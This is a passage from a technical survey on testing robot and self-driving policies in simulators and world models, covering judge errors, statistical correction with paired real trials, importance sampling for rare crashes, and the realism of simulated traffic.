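Such errors affect scores more in longer runs. Suppose each second has a 1% chance of an error that spoils the video, and the judge counts every spoiled run as a failure. An eight-second run then has a 92% chance of avoiding such an error, and a 30-second run has a 74% chance. A policy that really succeeds 80% of the time would score 74% in the short runs and 59% in the long ones.

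World model errors can also change how policies rank. For example, a quick policy might finish in 10 seconds and succeed 75% of the time in reality, while a careful one takes 25 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time. With the same 1% chance of an error per second, the world model would score them at 68% and 62%, ranking the better policy second only because it is slower.

Researchers disagree on whether world models overrate or underrate policies. The Gemini Robotics policies scored lower in the Veo simulator than on the robot, while those in *Interactive World Simulator* scored slightly higher in simulation than on the real arm. Scores can be too low because simulated objects sometimes vanish or change shape, which turns successes into failures. They can be too high because demonstrations mostly show people succeeding, so a model trained on them has few examples of dropped cups and may generate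 a secure grasp where a real cup would slip. Which effect is larger probably depends on the training recordings, the length of the runs and the kind of mistakes the policy makes. A tester therefore can't assume that an untried world model's scores will be too low.

### The judge as a second source of error

In a hand-built simulator, a program can read the cup's position and check whether it is in the bowl. A world model produces only pictures, so a person or another model has to judge the result from them. People did this for the Veo tests, a reliable but slow method. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge all 4,186 videos.

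They had the judge score progress through the task from 0 to 5 instead of simply marking success or failure. If a policy picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, the policy would fail under a success-or-failure verdict because of the world model's error. With the scale, it keeps the credit it earned before the video went wrong. The judge looks for impossible events in the wrist camera's view, where they mostly occur, and assesses progress in the two fixed views.

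This seems fairer, but the judge must distinguish the world model's errors from the policy's. If a cup disappears from view, the world model may have failed to render it, or the policy may have knocked it off the table. A judge that attributes too many errors to the world model will miss real policy failures and score the policy too highly.

A high correlation reveals little about the judge's accuracy. Let p be the true success rate in the videos, a the probability that the judge passes a failed run, and b the probability that it fails a successful one. The measured success rate is

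m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a policy that succeeds in 80% of videos scores 66%, and one that succeeds in 20% scores 24%. Both scores are wrong, but m rises linearly with p, so with enough runs the correlation between m and p across policies is still 1. The judge's errors reduce the 60-point difference to 42 points, so distinguishing two similar policies takes roughly twice as many runs.

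The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every policy. If the judge is more lenient towards smooth movements than jerky ones, for instance, a policy could rank higher because it moves smoothly. Having people score a sample of videos from each policy would reveal this, and would take far less work than running new trials on the robot.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The weakest claim, that a policy can fail in a particular way, is well supported where researchers reproduced the failure on a real robot. The Gemini Robotics Team used edited images to search for unsafe behaviour that would be risky to provoke on a real robot. A language model helped select scenes containing a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, such as a request to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles is dangerous. The team found potentially unsafe behaviour in the generated videos, then reproduced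 examples on the real robot. *SIMPLER* also confirmed a simulated weakness on real hardware. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's own arm, so Li and colleagues covered the real arm with gift-wrapping paper. Octo-Base's success rate in picking up the can fell from 29% to zero, while RT-1-X, which had been less sensitive in simulation, fell from 76% to 52%.

The evidence also supports using simulators to rank policies, provided that the policies differ clearly in quality and learned from the same kind of data, and that the simulator matches the real set-up. Under those conditions, both hand-built simulators and world models have ranked policies well in several independent studies. The published correlations give little assurance that simulators can correctly rank policies within a few points of each other.

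A simulator's results can correlate closely with real ones and still give the wrong failure rate. Li and colleagues ran the can task in two physics engines, SAPIEN and Isaac Sim, using the method that varies the scene's appearance. The correlations with reality were almost the same, 0.960 and 0.973. But the fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 90% of runs in SAPIEN and 41% in Isaac Sim, compared with 85% on the real robot. Even with the better method of matching appearance, simulated and real success rates on the can task differed by a statistically significant amount for three of the six policies. A developer who needs a failure rate has to measure the simulator's bias with real trials of the policy and correct for it.

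None of these studies supports a claim that serious failures are rare, and most did not measure harm. They recorded whether the arm completed its task, which does not distinguish a harmless miss from a failure that breaks the robot. The barely trained RT-1 completed about 14% of the drawer tasks in SIMPLER, but operators stopped testing it on the real robot after two trials because they thought it might damage the machine.

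## Correcting a simulated score with a few real trials

A simulator that gives the wrong success rate can still help a developer estimate the right one. The developer runs the policy many times in simulation and a few times in reality, pairs each real trial with a simulated copy of the same scene, and uses the differences in outcome to correct the simulated average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) applies this idea to robot arms with a method called SureSim. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) applies a similar method to self-driving cars and a four-legged robot.

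SureSim adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. In astronomy, for instance, people label some photographs of galaxies as spiral or not, and a computer-vision model labels the rest. Sim2Val uses control variates, a standard technique that makes an estimate of one quantity more precise by using a second quantity correlated with it.

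### Why the simulator's bias cancels

Let Yᵢ be the real result in scene i (1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or a score in between) and fᵢ the simulated result in a copy of that scene. The tester has n such pairs and the results fⱼ′ of N further simulated runs. The estimate of the policy's real average is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ′ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the simulated average. The second, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average difference between reality and simulation in the paired trials. If a policy succeeds in 70% of simulated runs but only 50% of real ones, the first term averages 0.70, the second averages −0.20, and their sum averages 0.50. In general,

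E[μ̂] = E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]

The simulator's average drops out whatever its value, so the estimate is unbiased even when the simulator is badly wrong. This requires the scenes in both terms to come from the same distribution, namely the conditions in which the robot will work. A single estimate can still be off by chance, and its variance shows by how much:

Var(μ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

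More simulated runs shrink the first part towards zero but don't change the second part, which depends on how much the simulator's error varies from one trial to the next. If a simulator overstated every score by exactly 0.2, a single paired trial would be enough to correct it. A simulator that overstates scores in some scenes and understates them in others may be right on average, but establishing that takes many real trials.

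### An example with 50 paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time in both simulation and reality, and the tester has 50 paired trials and 1,000 further simulated runs. The variance of a single result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the 50 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.25/50), or about 0.071.

If simulation and reality agree on 90% of the paired trials, the difference Y − f is zero in those trials and 1 or −1 in the rest, so its variance is 0.1. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.25/1000 + 0.1/50), or about 0.047. Getting the same precision without a simulator would take about 111 real trials, more than twice the 50 used here.

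If the simulated and real results agree only half the time, the variance of the difference is 0.5, twice that of the real results. The standard error rises to about 0.10, and the tester would do better to use the real trials alone. The simulator improves the estimate only when agreement is above about 76%.

A tuned weight β prevents this loss by controlling how much the simulator counts:

μ̂(β) = (β/N) Σⱼ fⱼ′ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − βfᵢ)

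With β = 1 this is the earlier estimate, and with β = 0 it is the average of the real trials. Any fixed β leaves it unbiased, because the simulator's average still cancels. Luo and colleagues derive the weight that makes the variance smallest, and the variance that results:

β* = N/(N + n) · Cov(Y, f)/Var(f)

Var(μ̂) = (Var(Y)/n) · (1 − N/(N + n) · ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the paired real and simulated results. The last factor is at most 1, so with the best weight, using the simulator cannot make the estimate worse. The table shows the results of both versions for the example.

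| Agreement on paired trials | Standard error, β = 1 | Equivalent real trials | Standard error, best β | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.047 | 111 | 0.044 | 128 |
| 75% | 0.072 | 48 | 0.062 | 66 |
| 50% | 0.101 | 24 | 0.071 | 50 |

The tester has to estimate β from the paired trials, so the protection is not quite complete. Using the same trials to choose β and to compute the final estimate also introduces a bias. Luo and colleagues describe this bias as very small, and using separate data would remove it.

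### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested how well two policies handled objects they had not trained on. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The policies controlled a Franka arm with the real objects and a simulated copy of the arm with the models. The additional simulated runs used more than 2,100 objects from an existing library.

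The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The second was π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. Both policies could earn partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp. Each experiment used 60 paired trials, and the researchers repeated the calculation on 100 random draws from their data. They measured the saving in real trials by counting how many a conventional method needed for an equally narrow 90% confidence interval.

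| Policy tested | Average real score | Correlation of paired results | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, each "trial" was the average of five real runs with one object, so 60 trials took 300 runs.

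SureSim keeps the weight at 1, so an uninformative simulator can make the estimate less precise. In the last row, the differences vary more than the real scores, and SureSim did not beat the conventional method. π0 almost always succeeded from those three positions, so there was very little variation for the simulator to predict.

The fourth position was hard both in simulation and in reality, which seems to explain much of the correlation in the middle row. If so, the researchers could have used this difference in difficulty without a simulator. The published averages imply that π0 scored about 0.35 from the fourth position. Dividing the real trials equally among the four positions would have removed the variation between positions and left a variance of about 0.063, lower than the 0.090 achieved with the simulator. The simulator is more useful when nobody can predict which scenes will be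 hard, as with the tomato policy and its many unfamiliar objects.

Simulation narrowed the interval for the tomato policy less than the variances suggest. With unlimited simulation, a variance of 0.054 instead of 0.104 should make the interval about 28% narrower, but with 700 additional simulated objects it was 14% narrower (0.160 against 0.187). Part of the shortfall is probably due to SureSim's stronger guarantee. Its intervals contain the true average with at least the stated probability for any number of trials and any distribution of scores within known limits. The usual intervals for control variates rely on a variance estimated from the same small sample, and they are too narrow if that estimate is too low. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulation, and found that the control-variate intervals contained the true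 average less often as they added simulated runs.

### Sim2Val on the road and on four legs

The largest saving in real trials comes from a driving study. Luo and colleagues used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives from the car's sensor logs. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated episodes at intersections, plus 781 simulated episodes without a real counterpart, and 75 pairs on curved roads, plus 423 without a real counterpart. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the centre of the lane. Simulated and real values had a correlation above 0.9, and the variance of the estimates fell by 70% to 83%.

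For the closest distance at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and the 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real episodes would have. That is close to the maximum of 919, which a perfect simulator would have reached by making every scene count as a real one. But a developer can't tell from an accurate average distance how often the car comes dangerously close to another.

Of these cases, only the four-legged robot had a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The researchers commanded the robot to move or turn at a certain speed and measured how far it departed from the command over two seconds. With 200 pairs and 400 further simulated runs, the correlation was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%.

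To improve on this, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the pairs to train a small neural network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation on the remaining pairs rose to 0.62. They report that the improvement would have taken 38% more real tests without simulation. That figure compares 200 real trials with 145 pairs and leaves out the 50 used for training. Including them brings the total to 195, so the saving almost disappears. The published variances imply that about 6% more real trials would have had the same effect. If some commands are harder to follow than others, the network may also have relied more on the command than on the simulator.

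### Agreement across policies is not enough

The correction depends on the correlation in these formulas, which measures whether one policy's simulated and real results vary together from scene to scene. This differs from the SRCC, which compares the average scores of several policies.

A simulator can rank policies correctly without reducing the number of real trials needed to estimate each policy's success rate. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real robot arm. The simulator ranked all five correctly, although every policy scored higher in simulation. A developer could use such a simulator to choose a policy, but could not tell from the ranking how many real trials it would save in estimating that policy's success rate. For example, if one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, both in simulation and in reality,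 the simulator ranks them correctly. Yet a policy's failure in a simulated scene may make its failure in the matching real scene no more or less likely. In that case, simulated and real results are uncorrelated within each policy, and the simulator saves no real trials.

The percentage of trials whose outcomes match in simulation and reality can mislead too. If a policy succeeds in 98% of runs in both, and the failures are unrelated, the outcomes match in 96% of trials, even though the simulated results don't help predict which real trials will fail.

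Even a perfect simulator's results may correlate weakly with real results, because the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position. Suppose half the scenes are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If the tester ran each scene once in simulation and once in reality, a simulator that reproduced both chances exactly would have a correlation of 0.64 with reality. Averaging many simulated runs of each scene would raise the correlation to 0.80. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 simulated runs for each real starting position, with the runs starting from slightly different positions within a 2 cm square.

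### Methods from 2026

Pairing is not always possible, because the tester may not know exactly where the objects stood in a real trial. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated copy with a neural network that predicts the real result from a description of the scene. In one experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red cube on a green one. The researchers trained the network on 5,000 runs of a different policy in simulation, then on 100 real runs of the policy under test. The network needed only a photograph of the starting scene, so they took 200 more photographs without running the robot.

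The network's predictions replace f in the estimator, and the real runs correct the predictions' bias. To keep the estimate unbiased, the researchers split the real runs into groups and used each group to correct the predictions of a network trained only on the other groups. This reduced the variance for every number of groups they tried. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a driving experiment in which a detailed simulation stood in for reality, so it does not yet show that the method reduces the number of road tests needed.

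Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that all such methods are limited by the scarcity of real trials, however abundant the simulation. They instead weight real results differently depending on what a collection of simulators predicts. This may bias the estimate, but it can reduce the total error if the variance falls by more than the square of the bias. In a test of how accurately a small robot arm placed a bucket, most of their simulator collections beat a plain average, but a deliberately skewed one did not. The practical version of the method does not guarantee how close its weights are to the ideal ones, so it is hard to rely on for a safety decision.

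Simulation is one of several ways to reduce the number of real trials. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a method for comparing policies that needs about 45% fewer real trials when it scores progress through a task instead of only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that methods combining real and simulated trials do not yet address such comparisons. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses the results so far to choose the most informative next trial, within a limit of 100 trials.

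### Conditions for a sound correction

Both the paired trials and the additional simulated runs must come from the conditions in which the policy will be used. Developers often collect data in interesting or dangerous situations, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and the corrected average then describes those situations. A mismatch between the two sets can also shift the estimate. In the SureSim experiment with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects, so the correction lowers the estimate of its real score from 0.825 to about 0.777. If the library objects were harder than the real ones, that reduction is an error, and the confidence interval does not account for it. Badithela and colleagues would have preferred to draw both sets from one large collection of real objects with matching models, but no such collection exists.

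The policy must also stay the same. In the marker-storing task that Ranawaka and colleagues used, the simulated score for the version of π0.5 trained on real data needs a correction of +40 points. Applying that correction to the version trained on simulated data would put its success rate at 100%, but its real rate was 20%. A developer who retrains a policy therefore needs new paired trials, although results from earlier versions can still help train a predictor like the one in X4Val.

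Finally, a few dozen trials provide very little information about rare failures. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of completing 50 paired trials without a failure. If the simulated copies also succeed, every difference is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's own failure rate, which the real trials have barely tested. An interval based on the observed variance would also be far too narrow, because the differences did not vary. The real trials alone leave much more uncertainty. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, and the same calculation gives 92.9% for 50 out of 50.

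Luo and colleagues leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), combined control variates with importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving and then reduces their weight in the average to compensate.

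## Searching simulation for a driving policy's rare failures

Road deaths are so rare per mile that a developer could test a self-driving car for years without learning whether it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show this, using a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

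If the chance of a death is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below p, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is about 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the RAND report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and a single death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before companies release the cars to the public.

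At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock's statement in Fortune (2016). Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, puts its total at nearly 200 million. A large fleet can approach the RAND distance, but only after years of carrying passengers, and after every software change it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. Testing for ordinary crashes takes far less driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, so about 1.5 million miles without one would support the same 95% claim.

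*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple simulator that covers 7.2 million km of driving an hour on one computer with eight graphics processors, for under $5 per million km. Simulating 275 million miles would take about 61 hours and cost at most about $2,200, but the result would measure only how often the policy causes a death in Gigaflow.

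Simulators that also render camera images are much slower, so testers cannot always simulate the whole distance. They can instead search for the conditions in which a policy fails, or make dangerous events more common and then correct the result for their increased frequency.

### Searching for conditions that cause a failure

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained reinforcement-learning agents at DeepMind for two simulated tasks. In the racing simulator TORCS, an agent drove on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other task, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose.

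The finished agents seldom failed. After training for about 300,000 episodes, the median humanoid agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Developers usually test for much less time than they train, so they would probably have concluded that this agent never falls.

An agent that almost never fails also provides few examples for learning which starting conditions lead to failure. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed often, to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The search draws many starting conditions at random, runs the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives median results over five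 agents per task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to the first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to the first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to the first failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The search draws its starting conditions from the same distribution as random testing, so any failure it finds could also have turned up in a random test.

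Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. The median humanoid agent took about 10,000 episodes to fall. One of the five agents never fell in these reruns because it had learned to handle those particular poses, though it still had other weaknesses.

The guided search has a related limitation, because the failures in its predictor's training data all come from weaker agents. Early versions of a driving policy might hit walls because they steer badly, while the finished one steers well but takes wet bends too fast. The predictor would then direct the search to tracks that are hard to steer, and the search might end without finding a failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors.

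### Making rare events common

A search can show that a policy fails, but not how often. Importance sampling estimates the rate. The tester draws the conditions x of each run from a distribution Q that contains many dangerous events, instead of the natural distribution P, and gives each failure a weight equal to the probability of its conditions under P divided by their probability under Q:

F̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ cᵢ, where Wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

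F̂ is the estimated failure rate, n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every condition in which the policy can fail.

Suppose that a vehicle ahead brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and that the policy crashes on 10% of those trips and on no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 trips. A thousand ordinary simulated trips would probably include no violent braking. If the tester makes the vehicle brake violently on half of the thousand trips, the policy will crash about 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need more than 5 million trips to match that precision.

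The estimated crash rate is proportional to the assumed natural frequency of violent braking. If the tester's traffic model has violent braking on one trip in 20,000 when the true rate is one in 10,000, every weight is half what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more simulations makes the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

A cause of crashes that the tester has overlooked is harder to notice. Suppose that on another 1 in 10,000 trips a pedestrian steps into the road, and the policy hits one in ten of them. The true crash rate is now 2 in 100,000. But the thousand test trips will contain only 0.05 such pedestrians on average, because the tester did not make them more common. Nearly every test will still give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, with the same small standard error. About one test in 200 will include a pedestrian crash, with a weight of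 about 2, which will raise its estimate to about 1 in 500. The estimates are correct on average, but a tester normally runs only one test.

Uesato and colleagues chose Q with their failure predictor. In theory, the most efficient Q is proportional to each condition's natural probability times the square root of its chance of failure. If two conditions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, a tester should draw it ten times as often. They measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Driving took 750 episodes instead of 11,000, and the humanoid took 15,000 instead of 510,000. They could check these estimates against plain random tests of 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, which nobody can do with a real car.

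The method also helped choose between versions of an agent. Random testing could not distinguish between 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, because none of the 36 fell during the tests. Importance sampling selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected on average.

### A real car in simulated traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic instead of the car under test. Nearly all the time, their simulated drivers behave as people do in recordings. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a probability that the network has learned. The weight of a run is then a product with one factor for each time step:

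W = Πₖ P(uₖ | sₖ) / Q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the other drivers do in it.

Ordinary training failed on a simpler version of this task because almost all driving is uneventful, and the informative moments were too rare for the network to learn from. The researchers therefore removed every time step when a crash was not a realistic possibility, 99.3% of the total, and joined up the rest. With this change, the network learned to cause crashes.

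Feng and colleagues' basic experiment simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic and once in 312 in adversarial traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact. They required a 90% confidence interval extending no more than 30% either side of the estimated crash rate. Simulation with natural traffic reached that precision after about 30 crashes, which took 190 million drives. Adversarial traffic needed 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer. On other simulated highways and over longer trips, it reduced the driving needed by a factor of about 940 to 2,300.

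They then put a real car on two test tracks, a 4-km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test site. The car, a Lincoln hybrid, ran the open-source driving software Autoware. A simulator tracked its movements and surrounded it with virtual vehicles, and the car responded to them as if they were on the road. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 runs on the highway and 117 in the urban area. Without the adversarial traffic, the same precision would have taken about 25 million and 21 million runs, more than 100,000 times as many.

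These results include the effects of the car's real brakes, steering and computer delays, which removes much of the reality gap in dynamics. The other drivers were still simulated, and the car's sensors never had to detect a physical vehicle. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average equals the result in their simulated natural traffic. How close that is to the crash rate on a public road depends on how faithfully the simulated traffic reproduces the way people drive. Because the factors in W multiply, errors in the traffic can compound. If a crash requires three unusual manoeuvres, and each is twice as common in reality as in the simulator, the estimate will be one eighth of the true rate. The study also varied only the road layout and the movements of vehicles, and not other conditions such as weather.

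One of their side experiments shows how an adversarial test can go wrong without any outward sign. When the network learned only from situations it was producing itself, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers noticed because they had run more than 200 million natural drives for comparison. A developer who uses the method to avoid running that many drives will not have this comparison.

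### Traffic that reacts

The easiest way to fill a simulated road is to replay recorded traffic, but the recorded vehicles follow their original paths whatever the tested car does. If the policy brakes for a junction earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind will run into the tested car. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that replay makes other drivers seem far more aggressive than they are.

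Simulated drivers that follow a simple rule can make a policy look safer than it is, whereas replayed traffic creates false alarms. One widely used rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), adjusts each car's acceleration to the vehicle ahead. Montali and colleagues consider such drivers too accommodating, since the drivers make room for a policy that pushes in.

Many researchers now train neural networks on recordings to produce drivers that react as people would. The challenge, which Waymo set up in 2023, compares such networks. An entrant receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next 8 seconds for every road user in the scene, up to 128 of them, in steps of a tenth of a second. The entrant does this 32 times per scene. Scoring depends on whether what really happened looks probable among the 32 versions. For each of nine quantities, including speed, distance to the nearest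 object, collisions and departures from the road, the organisers build a histogram of the simulated values and look up the probability of the recorded one:

m = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log q̂(oₜ) )

T is the number of time steps, oₜ is the recorded value at step t, and q̂ is that value's probability in the histogram. The realism score is a weighted average of the nine results, in which collisions and road departures count double.

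Road users that simply kept their speed and direction scored 0.287 in 2023, and the best entry scored 0.645. Copying the recordings themselves scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, on the 2024 edition. (Waymo has revised the scoring, so figures from different editions are not strictly comparable.)

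A high realism score means that ordinary driving looks right, but it is a poor guide to crashes. Collisions account for about 18% of the score. If each simulated car crashed in 1% of its eight-second runs where the real one did not, it would crash about every 13 minutes, but the score would fall by only about 0.002. A more realistic agent can even collide more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a network trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than agents that scored 0.68 and 0.725.

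Montali and colleagues also worry about rare events. Their recordings contain few crashes or close calls, and several entrants in the 2023 challenge designed their methods to avoid collisions. Real traffic includes distracted drivers, so removing collisions makes the simulated road safer than the real one. Some methods delete collisions after simulating them, which can remove crashes that the tested car caused and make its driving look better than it is. The challenge also didn't allow road users to enter a scene after the start, so a pedestrian could not step out from behind a parked van.

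The recordings also show only how people reacted to the car that made them. A policy that merges more boldly will provoke reactions that were never recorded, and the realism score does not measure whether the simulated reactions are right. Montali and colleagues suggest running the simulated traffic against driving policies that its developers have not seen. This would show how the traffic handles unfamiliar driving, but testers would still need real data on how people respond to it.

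### A policy that learned to drive among copies of itself

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their policy without recordings. In Gigaflow, the same neural network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, and learns from all their experience at once (self-play). Each road user has its own randomly chosen priorities, which the others cannot observe. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against traffic. A training run covers 1.6 billion km.

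The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, in three simulators that other teams had built. CARLA has hand-designed scenarios, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded scenes and move the other vehicles with versions of the IDM. The policy outperformed the best earlier policies in all three, even though each of those had been built or trained for one particular simulator. By contrast, when Truong and colleagues moved a policy for a four-legged robot to a second simulator, its success rate fell by more than half. The Gigaflow result is therefore good evidence that the policy did not depend on errors peculiar to its own simulator, but none of these tests involved a real car.

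Its remaining failures mostly exposed faults in the tests. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined every one:

| Cause of the collision in Waymax | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the simulated vehicles, such as swerving into the car | 104 | 55.6% |
| The scene began with the car already in collision, usually with a pedestrian | 78 | 41.7% |
| The policy was at fault and could have avoided it | 5 | 2.7% |

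In nuPlan, nine of 15 collisions were attributed to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In CARLA, traffic jams caused by the simulator's own vehicles accounted for 33% of all recorded infractions.

The policy's collision rate in Waymax was 0.42% or 0.011%, depending on which collisions count. Excluding scenes that began in a collision is clearly right, but excluding every collision that another driver caused is more debatable, because real people also swerve and run red lights, and a careful driver avoids some of the resulting crashes. The researchers were also judging their own policy, although they published videos of all the infractions. With only five avoidable collisions left, the simulator can hardly measure any further improvement.

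Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. This is nearly four times the human figure of 800,000 km per police-reported crash, and about 120 times the 24,800 km per crash that *Building reliable sim driving agents* gives for human drivers in San Francisco. The two human figures differ by a factor of 32, so even with perfect simulated traffic, the comparison would depend heavily on which roads are chosen and what counts as a crash.

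*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later project that had less success with the same approach. It trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to use them. In CARLA and Waymax, these policies fell short of Gigaflow's. They ignored stop signs, exploited how the reward worked at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. This reliance is a natural result of self-play, since a policy that has driven only among copies of itself may learn that other vehicles will give way. Testing it in the same traffic would not reveal the problem, because the other vehicles there do give way.

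### Waymo's world model

Waymo says its driving software covers billions of simulated miles, and in February 2026 it announced a world model to generate some of them. The Waymo World Model is adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates what the car's cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) would record. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and other vehicles, or make the car take a different route from the one it took. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant.

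The simulator that Luo and colleagues used reconstructed recorded drives, and its distances to other vehicles closely matched those on the road. According to Waymo, however, images from purely reconstructive methods break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, while those from Waymo's own model remain realistic.

The announcement supports this with videos but gives no figures for how well the model's images match real sensor data, how well its road users match real ones, or whether the driving software fails in the same situations in simulation and on the road. Waymo's cars have driven far enough that it could measure all three for ordinary driving. It has no real data to compare with the simulated elephant, so any confidence in that scene must come from how well the model reproduces other events that Waymo has recorded but did not use in training.

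The model also has to predict other people's behaviour more accurately for some uses than for others. Waymo mentions replaying an encounter in which its car yielded, to see whether it could safely have gone first. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done, which the original recording does not show. A test of whether the car detects a tumbleweed depends much less on other people's behaviour.

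### Simulators that disagree

If two simulators give different results for the same policy in the same scenario, at least one of them misrepresents real driving. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes a study that ran the same tests of a driver-assistance system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two physics-based simulators used in the car industry, to find out how much the choice of simulator affects the results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several studies whose results differed between simulators, or between repeated runs in the same one.

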